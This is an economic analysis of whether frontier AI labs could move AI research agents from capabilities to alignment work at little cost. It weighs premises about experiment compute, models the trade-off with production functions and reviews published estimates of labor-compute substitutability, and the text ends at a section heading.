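# Experiment compute and the cost of moving AI research agents to alignment work

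## The argument and its premises

Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable models, now give much of their day-to-day research work to AI research agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as writing code, designing experiments and interpreting results. A lab can assign its agents to capabilities work, to make its models able to do more, or to alignment work, to make them reliably do what people intend. An agent working on alignment is not working on capabilities, so a lab that moves agents from capabilities to alignment should expect slower progress on capabilities.

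According to one argument, an AI lab could move research agents to alignment work without falling far behind in capabilities research. Capabilities research needs computing power ("compute") for experiments and training, as well as people or agents to think and write code. If the lab is short of compute rather than agents, extra agents add little to this research. The argument concerns only the immediate effect on one lab's progress, not how rivals would respond, how long the alignment work would take, or how a slowdown would compound over time.

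### How a frontier model improves

A typical improvement begins as an idea, such as a new way of arranging the network's layers or a better filter for the training text. Someone writes the code and trains two small models, one with the change and one without. If the change helps, the team repeats the comparison on larger models. If it still helps, the lab includes it in the large training run that produces its next model.

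Labs run the larger tests, even though they cost far more than the small ones, because results can change with model size. For example, multi-query attention cuts the memory that a language model needs for attention, the operation that relates each word to the others around it. When the technique appeared in 2019, researchers tried it mainly on small models, where memory was not much of a constraint, and its benefits were not obvious. According to the research group Epoch AI, it became a crucial optimization once models grew. A team that relied only on small tests could easily have dropped it.

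Experiments also inform decisions about large training runs. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* is an interview with Ted Moskovitz, who leads the Science of Scaling team at Anthropic. It describes how useful results go up to the people who make those decisions, so that they can reduce their uncertainty before they commit the compute.

Research labor is the thinking and engineering that research requires, whether people or agents do it. It includes more than having ideas and coding them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of agents in its own research organization, also lists writing the evaluations used to judge a model, building the infrastructure for tests at scale, catching bugs during training and merging successful ideas into a core run. A failure at any one step can hold up the rest.

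An AI lab uses compute in three ways. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas, and training compute is used for the large runs that produce a new model. Inference compute is used to run trained models, both for customers and as the lab's own agents. If an agent spends an hour writing a test and then runs it overnight on a few hundred chips, the writing uses inference compute and the run uses experiment compute.

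Better algorithms and data let a lab get more capability from the same training compute, a gain researchers call software progress. Software progress and growth in training compute together make up capabilities progress, the overall rate at which a lab's models become more capable. Nobody measures software progress well. Epoch AI warns that some existing estimates could change by close to a factor of ten if some of their statistical assumptions were relaxed, and that most of the progress might come from better data rather than new algorithms.

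### What research agents do in late 2026

Agents already supply most of the working hours in at least one lab. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as a workday. Before June, agents worked fewer total hours than humans. In January the agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. They still do a lot of that, but they now do noticeably more technical help and run monitoring. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning remained a very small fraction of the agents' output.

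AI agents are much better at some jobs than at others. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates for October. Without human help, agents finished an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models.

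Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Gemini development at Google DeepMind, has said that agents there also control part of the lab's compute and use it to run experiments for the next Gemini (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*). The lab has not said how large that part is.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the outside evaluator METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. AI is particularly weak at invention. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which recent models had to invent a training method as good as one from a human-written paper the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain,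 after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time.

### The argument in four premises

1. Software progress needs both research labor and experiment compute.
2. Experiment compute is the scarcer of the two, so the last agents a lab adds contribute little.
3. The chips that run those agents would also add little if the lab used them for experiments instead.
4. Alignment research can use the labor without much experiment compute.

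Conclusion: a lab can move those agents to alignment at little cost to its capabilities progress.

Premise 4 implies that agents moved to alignment would have useful work to do and would not take experiment compute away from capabilities research. If they needed experiments on the same scale as the agents who stayed in capabilities, the move would still hold back that research by taking its compute.

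The argument grew out of a forum exchange in 2025. Michael Dickens asked why AI companies would use human-level AI for alignment when they put most of their human researchers on capabilities. One reply was that safety research might gain relatively more from labor, and capabilities research relatively more from compute. Another commenter described a lab where most resources still go to capabilities but the surge of new labor helps safety more. Both replies are weaker claims than the four premises. They compare the value of an extra agent in the two fields, and that agent could be worth more in alignment even if moving it there set capabilities research back a good deal.

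### Marginal and total contribution

The second premise is about the last agents a lab adds, but it is easy to misread as a claim about all of them. Economists distinguish an input's total contribution, which is what would be lost without any of it, from its marginal contribution, which is what the last unit adds.

A hypothetical biology laboratory has one microscope, which runs ten hours a day and takes an hour per sample. Each scientist can prepare and interpret two samples a day, so five scientists keep the microscope fully used and produce ten results a day. If the lab hires fifteen more, it still gets ten. The scientists' total contribution is all ten results, since there would be none without them, but the marginal contribution of the twentieth scientist is zero. The lab could move fifteen scientists to another project without losing any results. Those fifteen are surplus labor, meaning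 research labor whose removal would barely slow progress. If the lab moved eighteen, the remaining two would produce four results a day, a loss of 60%.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes the same dependence in AI research. People need compute to find out which of their ideas are good, and without their ideas there are no useful experiments to run on the chips. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* offers a looser parallel from other sciences. It covers a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI a great deal but that it helps less in the laboratory.

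Compute can therefore be a bottleneck without extra labor being useless. Calling the microscope a bottleneck means that a second one would raise output. A twenty-first scientist adds nothing in the example only because the scientists there do nothing but prepare and read samples. In a real lab with a fully booked microscope, apparently surplus scientists could still contribute. They would argue over which ten of their forty candidate samples deserved a slot, and one of them might work out how to image a sample in half an hour, which would double the microscope's capacity. How fast the value of extra labor falls as compute runs short depends on how the two inputs combine, which economists describe with a production function.

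The argument is also much more plausible if the lab moves some of its agents than if it moves all of them. At OpenAI's August ratio, agents accounted for 3.1 of every 4.1 workdays, or about 76%. An agent's workday may well be worth less than a person's, but taking all the agents off capabilities would still be a far larger loss than sending away the twentieth scientist.

The microscope example leaves out the fact that AI agents run on chips, many of which the lab could use for experiments instead. Suppose the biology lab could similarly trade each scientist's pay for one more hour of microscope time a day. Its best plan would be to make this trade for ten of its twenty scientists. The other ten could prepare twenty samples a day, the lab would have twenty hours of microscope time, and output would double. If the lab instead sent fifteen scientists to another project along with their pay,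 it would keep the ten results a day it already had but give up the ten more it could have had.

Premise 3 rules this case out, but it is in tension with premise 2. The scarcer experiment compute is, the less an extra agent is worth and the more the chips it runs on are worth. In a severe shortage, a lab would therefore lose little by giving up the agents themselves but a lot by giving up their chips, unless the agents use only a small part of its compute.

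### What would make each premise false

Software progress would not need both labor and compute if agents could improve algorithms by reasoning alone, or could predict from tiny tests what happens in large models. Extra labor would then keep speeding up progress however little compute the lab had, and moving agents to alignment work would slow progress substantially. The premise would also fail if an automated search could find improvements with hardly any research labor. Moving agents would then slow progress very little, though for a different reason from the one in the argument. The history of multi-query attention is evidence against the general claim that small tests are enough.

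Compute is not the scarcer input if a lab has enough of it to run more experiments than it has good ideas or working code for. OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks diminish, which suggests that labor was still holding back some of the work in September. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding is hard to reconcile with a compute shortage so severe that more labor adds nothing. But the evidence is weaker than it may sound, because a lab that keeps adding compute could see no bottleneck ahead and still gain little from extra agents alone.

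One half of this premise can also hold without the other. The agents in Owen and Bye's test fell short even though they had compute available, so they probably needed better ideas or judgment. Such agents might add little to the inventive part of capabilities research whether or not compute is scarce. Moving them to alignment would then take little away from capabilities research, but a lab would also have less reason to expect much from them in alignment.

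The claim about chips would be false if agents used a substantial part of the compute that could otherwise run experiments. Switching compute between uses looks practical. In *Krishna Rao* (2026), an interview on the podcast Invest Like the Best, Anthropic's finance chief describes using the same compute interchangeably for model development, for speeding up the company's own work and for serving customers. The share that agents use may change quickly, since monthly doubling, the rough pace reported in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, would mean eightfold growth in three months. Emberson values OpenAI's use at the prices it charges outside developers.

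Premise 4 would fail if useful alignment work needed large experiments about as often as capabilities work does, or if something other than labor held it back. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, disputes that AI capability limits alignment research and points to structural barriers instead. If that is right, a lab could lose almost nothing by giving up its surplus agents and get little alignment progress in return. Dickens raised a doubt about compute in the original exchange, suggesting that if Anthropic must build frontier systems to do safety research on them, as it has maintained, its alignment experiments will probably need more and more compute as the models grow.

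## How much progress is lost when labor is removed

If a lab moves a fifth of its research labor to alignment, how much software progress slows depends on how labor and experiment compute combine. A production function gives the output for any quantities of these inputs, so a lab that knew its own could calculate its output before and after the move. Nobody knows the right function for AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that it depends on how much extra intelligence helps with research and on how AI systems differ from people, and that researchers understand both poorly. Economists have two standard functions to try, but they give very different answers.

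### The Cobb–Douglas and CES functions

The Cobb–Douglas function raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results. With S for the rate of software progress, L for research labor and C for experiment compute, it is

S = L^a × C^(1−a)

where a is between 0 and 1. The exponent a is labor's output elasticity, which is the percentage change in output when labor changes by 1% and compute stays the same. If a is 0.5, then 1% more labor gives about 0.5% more software progress, whether the lab has a hundred agents or a million.

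The CES function (short for "constant elasticity of substitution") lets labor's output elasticity change as labor becomes plentiful or scarce relative to compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI research in a form equivalent to

S = [γ × C^r + (1−γ) × L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ−1)/σ

The weight γ sets how much compute counts relative to labor. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one replaces the other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to chips, a lab that minimizes the cost of a fixed output will use about σ% more chips per researcher. When σ is above 1, labor and compute are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can do. At exactly 1, the CES function becomes Cobb–Douglas.

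At the lower extreme, where σ is 0, the inputs are perfect complements and output equals whichever input is smaller (in units where one unit of labor keeps one unit of compute busy). In the laboratory with one microscope, for example, five scientists kept the microscope fully used and the next fifteen added nothing. Removing labor also has no effect in a model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), where the pace of algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute and on how many ideas researchers have already found. Labor is left out partly to simplify the mathematics, and an appendix relaxes this assumption by adding human researchers, so the model is poor evidence that labor contributes nothing.

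### Greenblatt's model

Ryan Greenblatt put numbers on the Cobb–Douglas function in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Anthropic had reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain from its model Claude Mythos Preview, without making clear what that meant. Greenblatt doubted the figure and wanted to know what it would imply if it were true. His best guess for software progress was

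S = L^0.55 × C^0.45

He meant this for changes of less than about thirtyfold in either input. He also found labor exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and noted that the choice makes a fairly large difference. He follows the labs closely, but these are his judgments and he did not fit them to data.

Software progress then accounts for about two thirds of capabilities progress, and growth in training compute accounts for the rest. If a lab's staff worked four times as fast, software progress would be about 2.15 times as fast and capabilities progress about 1.75 times as fast. Capabilities progress would double if staff worked about 5.3 times as fast.

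Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), from the same month, includes a similar calculation for the AI tools of the time. He guessed that the tools were as useful to engineers as working 1.6 times as fast, but that they sped up AI progress as a whole only 1.15 to 1.2 times. The gain shrinks because engineering is only part of research labor, labor is only one input to software progress, and software is only part of capabilities progress (here he put it at perhaps 60% or 80%). The effect of losing labor on capabilities progress shrinks for the same reasons.

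In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa also used a Cobb–Douglas function but gave labor a smaller role, with between 12% and 35% of the combined exponents. He calls his parameters educated guesses.

### A worked example

Suppose a lab starts with 1 unit of research labor and 1 unit of experiment compute, which together give a software progress rate of 1. AI agents then raise its labor to 10 while compute stays at 1. The lab is considering moving 20% or 50% of its labor to alignment.

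With Greenblatt's exponents, the agents have raised software progress by a factor of 10^0.55, or about 3.55. If the lab removes 20% of its labor, the factor falls to 8^0.55, or about 3.14, a loss of 12%. If it removes half, the factor falls to about 2.42, a loss of 32%.

Now take a CES function with σ = 0.5 and equal weights on the two inputs. The exponent r is then −1, and the formula simplifies to

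S = 2LC / (L + C)

Ten units of labor give a rate of only 20/11, or about 1.82. Removing 20% of the labor lowers the rate to 16/9, or about 1.78, a loss of 2%. Removing half lowers it to about 1.67, a loss of 8%.

The lab calculates capabilities progress by weighting software progress at two thirds and adding one third for training compute, which moving labor does not affect. With Greenblatt's exponents, moving 20% of labor lowers capabilities progress from about 2.70 to 2.43, or 10%. The 12% loss in software progress becomes 10% rather than 8% because software has sped up so much in the example that it now supplies 88% of capabilities progress instead of two thirds. In the CES case, capabilities progress falls from about 1.55 to 1.52, or 2%.

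| Function | Software progress lost, 20% of labor moved | Software progress lost, half moved | Capabilities progress lost, 20% moved | Capabilities progress lost, half moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb–Douglas, labor exponent 0.7 | 14% | 38% | 13% | 35% |
| Cobb–Douglas, labor exponent 0.55 | 12% | 32% | 10% | 28% |
| Cobb–Douglas, labor exponent 0.3 | 6% | 19% | 5% | 15% |
| CES, σ = 0.5, equal weights | 2% | 8% | 2% | 7% |
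| Perfect complements | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If an agent's workday counts the same as a person's, 20% of all labor would equal the work of about 26% of the agents at OpenAI's August ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays to each human workday.

### When labor becomes surplus

Under the Cobb–Douglas function, removing a given fraction of labor reduces progress by the same percentage however many agents the lab has. With Greenblatt's exponents, cutting labor by a fifth slows software progress by 12%, whether the lab goes from 10 units to 8 or from 1,000 to 800. Each extra unit adds less than the one before: the second adds 0.46 to the rate of progress, and the tenth adds 0.20. But a fifth of a large workforce contains more units than a fifth of a small one, and the two effects cancel exactly, so the lab never builds up surplus labor.

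A low enough exponent would still make the loss small. With an exponent of 0.12, the bottom of Kwa's range, losing a fifth of labor would reduce progress by about 3%. But the same cut would also have reduced progress by about 3% before any agents arrived. An exponent that low would therefore mean that labor had never mattered much, which is a different claim from saying that the last agents add little.

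In the CES example, by contrast, the loss depends heavily on how much labor there is. When the lab had 1 unit of each input, removing a fifth of its labor would have reduced progress by 11%, nearly as much as with Greenblatt's exponents. At 10 units of labor, the same cut reduces progress by 2%, and at 100 units by about 0.2%. So there is surplus labor only if labor and compute are complements and labor has outgrown compute. If the lab had 10 units of labor and raised its experiment compute to 10 as well, the loss would go back up to 11%.

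The labor surplus is temporary unless the number of agents keeps growing faster than the number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If a lab's experiment compute grew at that rate, it would catch up with a tenfold rise in labor in about two years.

The complementarity also has to be fairly strong for the loss to be small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models AI progress with a CES function whose median setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.87. With that value and equal weights, moving 20% of labor in the example would reduce software progress by about 9%, which is much closer to the Cobb–Douglas result than to the 2% loss at σ = 0.5. Kwa uses the simpler Cobb–Douglas function for a similar reason. In his forecasts, the ratio of labor to compute changes only ten- to a hundredfold, too little for mild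 complementarity to affect the results much.

The loss is small at σ = 0.5 because the lab is already close to the maximum rate of progress its compute allows. The rate, 2LC/(L + C), can be rewritten as 2C/(1 + C/L), which approaches 2C as labor grows without limit. With compute at 1, even unlimited labor would only double software progress from its starting rate. The lab with 10 units of labor has already reached 1.82, so adding or removing some agents changes the rate very little.

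With σ at 0.87, the rate of progress still has a ceiling, but the ceiling is about a hundred times the starting rate, and 10 units of labor bring the lab to only about 2.9 times that rate. The Cobb–Douglas function has no ceiling. According to Kwa, the AI Futures Project did not use it because it allows infinite compute to produce infinite progress with a fixed amount of labor. The group found this implausible, though Kwa found it less so.

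### Fewer copies or slower ones

The figures so far treat a 20% cut in labor as if everyone worked 20% more slowly, because Greenblatt's L stands for the speed of serial work. He measures AI's help as serial labor acceleration, the factor by which the existing staff would have to work faster, without AI, to get as much done as they do with it. Moving agents to alignment instead reduces parallel labor, since the remaining agents work as fast as before but there are fewer of them. Redwood Research describes a given increase in parallel labor as much less useful than the same increase in serial speed, so a cut in parallel labor should also slow progress much less than the same cut in serial speed.

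One reason is that two research teams could do the same work, and a second copy of the same paper is worth almost nothing, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Some research steps also have to wait for earlier ones. An agent that thinks twice as fast can read one result and set up the next experiment in half the time, but a second agent cannot start on that experiment before the first result is in. Someone also has to coordinate the work and combine the results.

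Duplication may be worse among AI agents than among people, because copies of one model tend to share the same biases. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have moved more slowly with a hundred Einsteins than with one Einstein and one Bohr. In other respects agents are easier to organize, because they can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training.

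Growth models usually represent the diminishing returns to adding workers with an exponent below 1, which Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calls the stepping-on-toes parameter. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, compares imaginary AI companies of different sizes. Its rough numbers imply an exponent of 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 employees and 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000. At 0.3, doubling the number of workers is worth about as much as making each of them 23% faster.

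With those two exponents, 0.3 and 0.7, losing 20% of the copies is like slowing everyone down by 6% to 14%. Under Greenblatt's formula, that reduces software progress by 4% to 8%, instead of 12%. Removing half the copies reduces it by 11% to 23%, instead of 32%. Diminishing returns to adding workers may also explain much of the gap between Greenblatt's and METR's estimates. Kwa's labor exponent already includes them, and multiplying Greenblatt's 0.55 by 0.3 or 0.7 gives a range of roughly 0.17 to 0.39, which overlaps with most of Kwa's range.

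In the CES example, the correction hardly changes the result because it has two opposing effects. Each copy the lab loses is worth less, but the tenfold rise in copies also amounts to only 2 to 5 units of labor in serial terms, so labor has not outgrown compute by as much. Removing a fifth of the copies then reduces software progress by between 2% and 3%, about the same as before.

Trammell argues that there is a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at any moment. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements. Beyond that limit, extra agents would be surplus even if the lab had plenty of compute. Agents who would only repeat one another's work on capabilities might not do so on alignment, because it is a different set of problems. Trammell thinks that a lack of researchers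 has usually constrained progress more than this limit has, but that this could change if the number of AI researchers grows very quickly.

### When people are the bottleneck

Agents can also be surplus because they are waiting for people. Both production functions above treat human and agent work as a single labor input, but agents still can't do some research tasks. In Kwa's model, once AI can do a task, it does it fast enough that the task never delays the others, so the speed of research depends on how fast people do the remaining tasks. A lab in this position could move agents away without slowing research until the remaining agents could no longer keep up with the people.

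Tadepalli derives a ceiling on research capacity for the same situation. He treats research as a range of tasks that complement one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. If AI can do half of the tasks, unlimited agents would raise research capacity to about 6 times what the same people could achieve alone. If AI can do 90% of them, the ceiling is about 370 times. His model leaves out experiment compute, so these numbers are not predictions of actual speed-ups. But they suggest that a labor surplus caused by tasks agents cannot do would shrink quickly as agents learned to do more of the work, while a surplus caused by scarce compute would not.

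### Where the balanced point lies

The CES example assumes that labor and compute were balanced before the agents arrived, so that 1% more of either would have helped equally. Greenblatt objects that arguments from CES functions tend to assume this about today's mix of inputs without defending it. He imagines a field with all of today's compute but only one researcher, Bob, who is as capable as the median employee of an AI company but thinks ten times more slowly. An economist in Bob's world could set both inputs to 1, choose σ = 0.5, and conclude that unlimited researchers would at most double the pace of progress. This conclusion is absurd because real AI labs progress far more than twice as fast as Bob would. The economist wrongly treated Bob's world as balanced when it has an enormous excess of compute.

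The objection also applies in the other direction. If today's researchers had only an abacus, the same reasoning would imply that all the chips in the world could at most double their progress.

In the worked example, the assumed starting balance between compute and labor affects the answer at least as much as the choice between the two functions. If the lab had ten times as much compute as its people could use effectively before the agents arrived, the tenfold rise in labor would only have restored the balance, and moving 20% of labor to alignment work would reduce software progress by 11%. If compute was already ten times too scarce, the same move would reduce progress by about 0.2%.

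The history of AI research gives some reason to doubt that compute and labor could have stayed in balance if they were strong complements. Greenblatt and Lifland note that research compute grew by more than seven orders of magnitude between 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet appeared, and 2025. Labor grew far less. If the two had been balanced in 2012 and σ were well below 1, additional compute should have become nearly worthless, yet labs kept spending heavily on it.

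Greenblatt and Lifland also consider what a company would lose by having much less labor. Their NormalCorp has 4,000 employees and a year to work. SlowCorp has the same total compute but only a week and 800 employees, none of them better than NormalCorp's median employee. They guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of its year. If so, they argue, a company with 200,000 world-class researchers working fifty times as fast should beat NormalCorp by a similar factor, and anyone who disagrees has to explain why the returns to labor stop just at NormalCorp's level. This makes it less likely that labor as a whole is close to useless. It is weaker evidence about moving agents to alignment work, because most of the larger company's advantage comes from speed and talent, and a lab that moves some of its copies keeps the speed and talent of the rest.

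There is a reasonable case for assuming that labor and compute were roughly balanced before agents spread. In 2025, labs were paying very high salaries for top researchers, and those researchers were asking for more compute, whereas Bob would have had no use for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a lab buys its inputs as cheaply as it can, each input's output elasticity equals its share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. That would put labor's elasticity at about a third, which is near the bottom of Greenblatt's range but well above zero.

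The historical objection is also weaker if the relevant input is the number of large experiments a lab can run. Each large experiment needs more compute as frontier models grow, so that number may have changed little even as total compute rose sharply. Labor and experiments could then have stayed roughly in balance for a decade, and a sudden rise in agent labor would disrupt that balance.

Greenblatt himself has suggested another way a low ceiling could exist, which he finds somewhat plausible. More compute might always speed up progress, while the benefit from extra labor stops growing at some multiple that hardly depends on the amount of compute. This could happen if there is a limit to how well anyone can design an experiment. Oddly, it implies that a lab that kept expanding labor and compute together would eventually gain nothing from the extra labor. It would also be the most favorable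 case for moving agents to alignment, since buying more chips would not eliminate the surplus labor.

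## Estimates of how far labor can replace compute

Whitfill and Wu published the first estimate of σ for frontier AI labs in August 2025. They were studying whether a shortage of compute would stop AI systems from rapidly improving themselves, but σ also affects what a lab loses when it moves agents to alignment. Their results depended heavily on how they measured compute. Using raw computing power, they estimated σ at about 2.58, which makes labor and compute strong substitutes. When they instead used the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning experiments close in size to the largest models, the estimate was about −0.10. This is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so labor and experiments would be close to perfect complements.

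### How prices reveal σ

Nobody has run the same lab twice with different mixes of staff and chips, so Whitfill and Wu looked at what labs bought as prices changed. The larger σ is, the more a cost-minimizing lab shifts toward compute when compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers. For the CES function, the relationship is

ln(C/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

where w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. A lab with a σ of 0.5 would use about 3 times as much compute per employee, so its compute bill would shrink relative to its payroll. With a σ of 1, it would use 10 times as much and the two bills would keep the same proportion. With a σ of 2.58, it would use about 380 times as much, and compute would take over most of the budget.

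The data are patchy. The 27 observations cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, and Anthropic and DeepSeek for only the last few years. The headcounts do not separate researchers from other staff. Some of the wages came from DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial statements, and the rest came from job postings and salary websites. For compute prices, Whitfill and Wu used rental rates for the chips each lab was probably using. They had no figures for experiment compute over time, so they assumed that it was one third of training compute at every lab in every year, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

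Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and compute per employee rose by more than the price change would explain if σ were 1. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the underlying data.

### Why counting experiments reverses the answer

The raw-compute version assumes that a given amount of compute is as useful for research on a huge model as on a small one. But labs test some ideas on large models, and the largest models keep growing. Suppose a lab has 10 units of compute for experiments and a frontier training run takes 10 units, so the lab can run one full-scale experiment. If both figures grow to 1,000 a few years later, the lab has a hundred times as much experiment compute but can still run only one full-scale experiment.

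Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version in which the compute input is the number of near-frontier experiments,

E = x × C/T

where T is training compute and x is the benefit of learning from smaller tests. If tests at a thousandth of full size predict reliably what happens at full size, x is 1,000 and the lab gets a thousand experiments instead of one. The value of x does not affect the estimate of σ as long as it stays constant. With this input, σ comes out at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for data errors. A negative σ is impossible in the model, since it would mean that a lab responds to higher wages by using more staff per experiment, so the natural reading is zero.

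Both versions start from the fact that compute took up a growing share of labs' spending. In the raw-compute version, compute became cheaper as its share grew, as would happen if labs were using it to replace staff. The experiments version uses the price of a whole near-frontier experiment. Chips became cheaper, but training runs grew fast enough that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Labs still spent a larger share of their money on experiments, as they would if they could not replace experiments with extra staff.

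It is unclear which version is right. The raw-compute version has somewhat better data. But if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate, which fell from 2.58 to −0.10. This is a reasonable argument against the raw-compute version, but it doesn't establish the other one, because adding a variable to a model that is wrong in some other way can make the model worse.

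The experiments version also has its own serious problem. If experiment compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so the data contain no information about how labs adjusted it. Training compute also ends up on both sides of the regression, which makes the close fit, with 98% of the variation explained, much weaker evidence than it seems. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed a lot.

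Later spending data give some reason to think it did. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The shares were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. So all other R&D compute at OpenAI cost about nine times as much as the final runs, whereas the study assumed it cost one third as much. Some of this other spending went to generating training data and to models that OpenAI never released. A constant error in this ratio would not bias σ, because only changes in the ratio over time affect σ. But the ratio was nearly three times as high at OpenAI as at MiniMax, so it is hard to believe that every lab's ratio stayed fixed for a decade.

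### What each result implies for moving agents

In the earlier worked example, where labor rises tenfold while compute stays the same, a σ of 2.58 means that moving 20% of labor to alignment would slow software progress by 16%, and moving half would slow it by 41%. Greenblatt's Cobb–Douglas function gives smaller losses of 12% and 32%. With a σ of 2.58, the losses also grow as the lab adds agents. Before the tenfold increase, moving 20% of labor would have slowed progress by only 10%. If labor can replace compute, a lab with many agents relies on them for most of its progress, so it never has a surplus of agents to move to alignment.

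If σ is zero and experiments are the compute input, the same lab could move 20% or 50% of its labor and lose nothing. The labor surplus might also last, because if the lab's frontier models grow as fast as its compute, buying more chips does not let it run more near-frontier experiments.

However, a σ of zero does not by itself keep the loss from moving agents small. A lab with more experiment slots than its agents could fill would be limited by labor rather than compute. It would lose the full 20% by moving a fifth of its labor, more than under any of the other estimates.

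The uncertainty in each estimate is smaller than the gap between them. A range of two standard errors either side of 2.58, using the larger standard error, runs from about 1.3 to 3.9. Even at 1.3, the lab in the example would lose 13% by moving a fifth of its labor. The corresponding range for the experiments version has an upper end of about 0.7, where the lab would lose about 7%. Better data of the same kind would therefore help less than finding out how much research depends on large experiments.

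### How well the estimates hold up

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with several changes. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| Change to the analysis | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| Only 2020 onward | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| 2024 left out | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
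| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to isolate price effects | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The study describes its results as qualitatively similar throughout, but this overstates the stability of the raw-compute estimate. Calculating compute prices differently lowers its σ to 0.89, which makes labor and compute slight complements and is close to the Cobb–Douglas value of 1. At that value, the loss from moving 20% of labor in the example would be 9% instead of 16%. Commenters on an early version of the study pointed out that better algorithms let each chip do more useful work, so the effective price of compute fell faster than rental rates suggest. Correcting for this would also pull the raw-compute estimate toward 1. The estimates from the experiments version look steadier, but they all depend on assuming a fixed ratio.

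The estimates may also suffer from simultaneity, because prices and purchases may both respond to something else. For example, if researchers become more productive and learn to use more chips, their wages and compute per employee both rise, even though the lab has not reacted to a price. The last row of the table uses only the wage differences that come from the local market for skilled labor, in an attempt to address this problem. The estimates barely change, although local wages predict relative prices much less well in the experiments version. The standard errors are also not very reliable, because there are only four labs.

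The method assumes that labs can buy as much of each input as they want at the going price, which commenters doubted. A lab may be unable to train and manage new staff as fast as it wants to hire them, and some labs got compute through investment deals instead of buying it at market prices. Staff are paid mostly in shares, which have risen enormously in value. A lab that wanted more researchers but could not absorb them would have a lot of compute per employee whatever the value of σ.

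Whitfill and Wu also treat all labor as the same. One commenter objected that faster or more capable workers might make up for scarce compute even if more workers could not. This objection is important to whether AI will greatly accelerate research, but it matters less for moving agents to alignment work, which changes only the number of copies.

Applying these estimates to AI agents also requires a large extrapolation from data on human staff. The data end in 2024, and the study assumes that AI did no research work before 2025. In the raw-compute version, compute per worker rose throughout the period, and a large increase in agents would lower it toward levels that labs have already experienced. In the experiments version, the number of experiments per worker was already falling as labs hired, and agents would reduce it far below anything in the data. The experiments estimate, which is the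 one that favors moving agents, therefore requires more extrapolation. σ may not be constant over such a range, or over time. The raw-compute estimate of σ is lower for the years since 2020, but its error is too large to establish a decline.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. They also write that it is unclear whether research needs more experiment compute as training runs grow. The two versions differ in whether they assume it does.

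### Factories and image recognition

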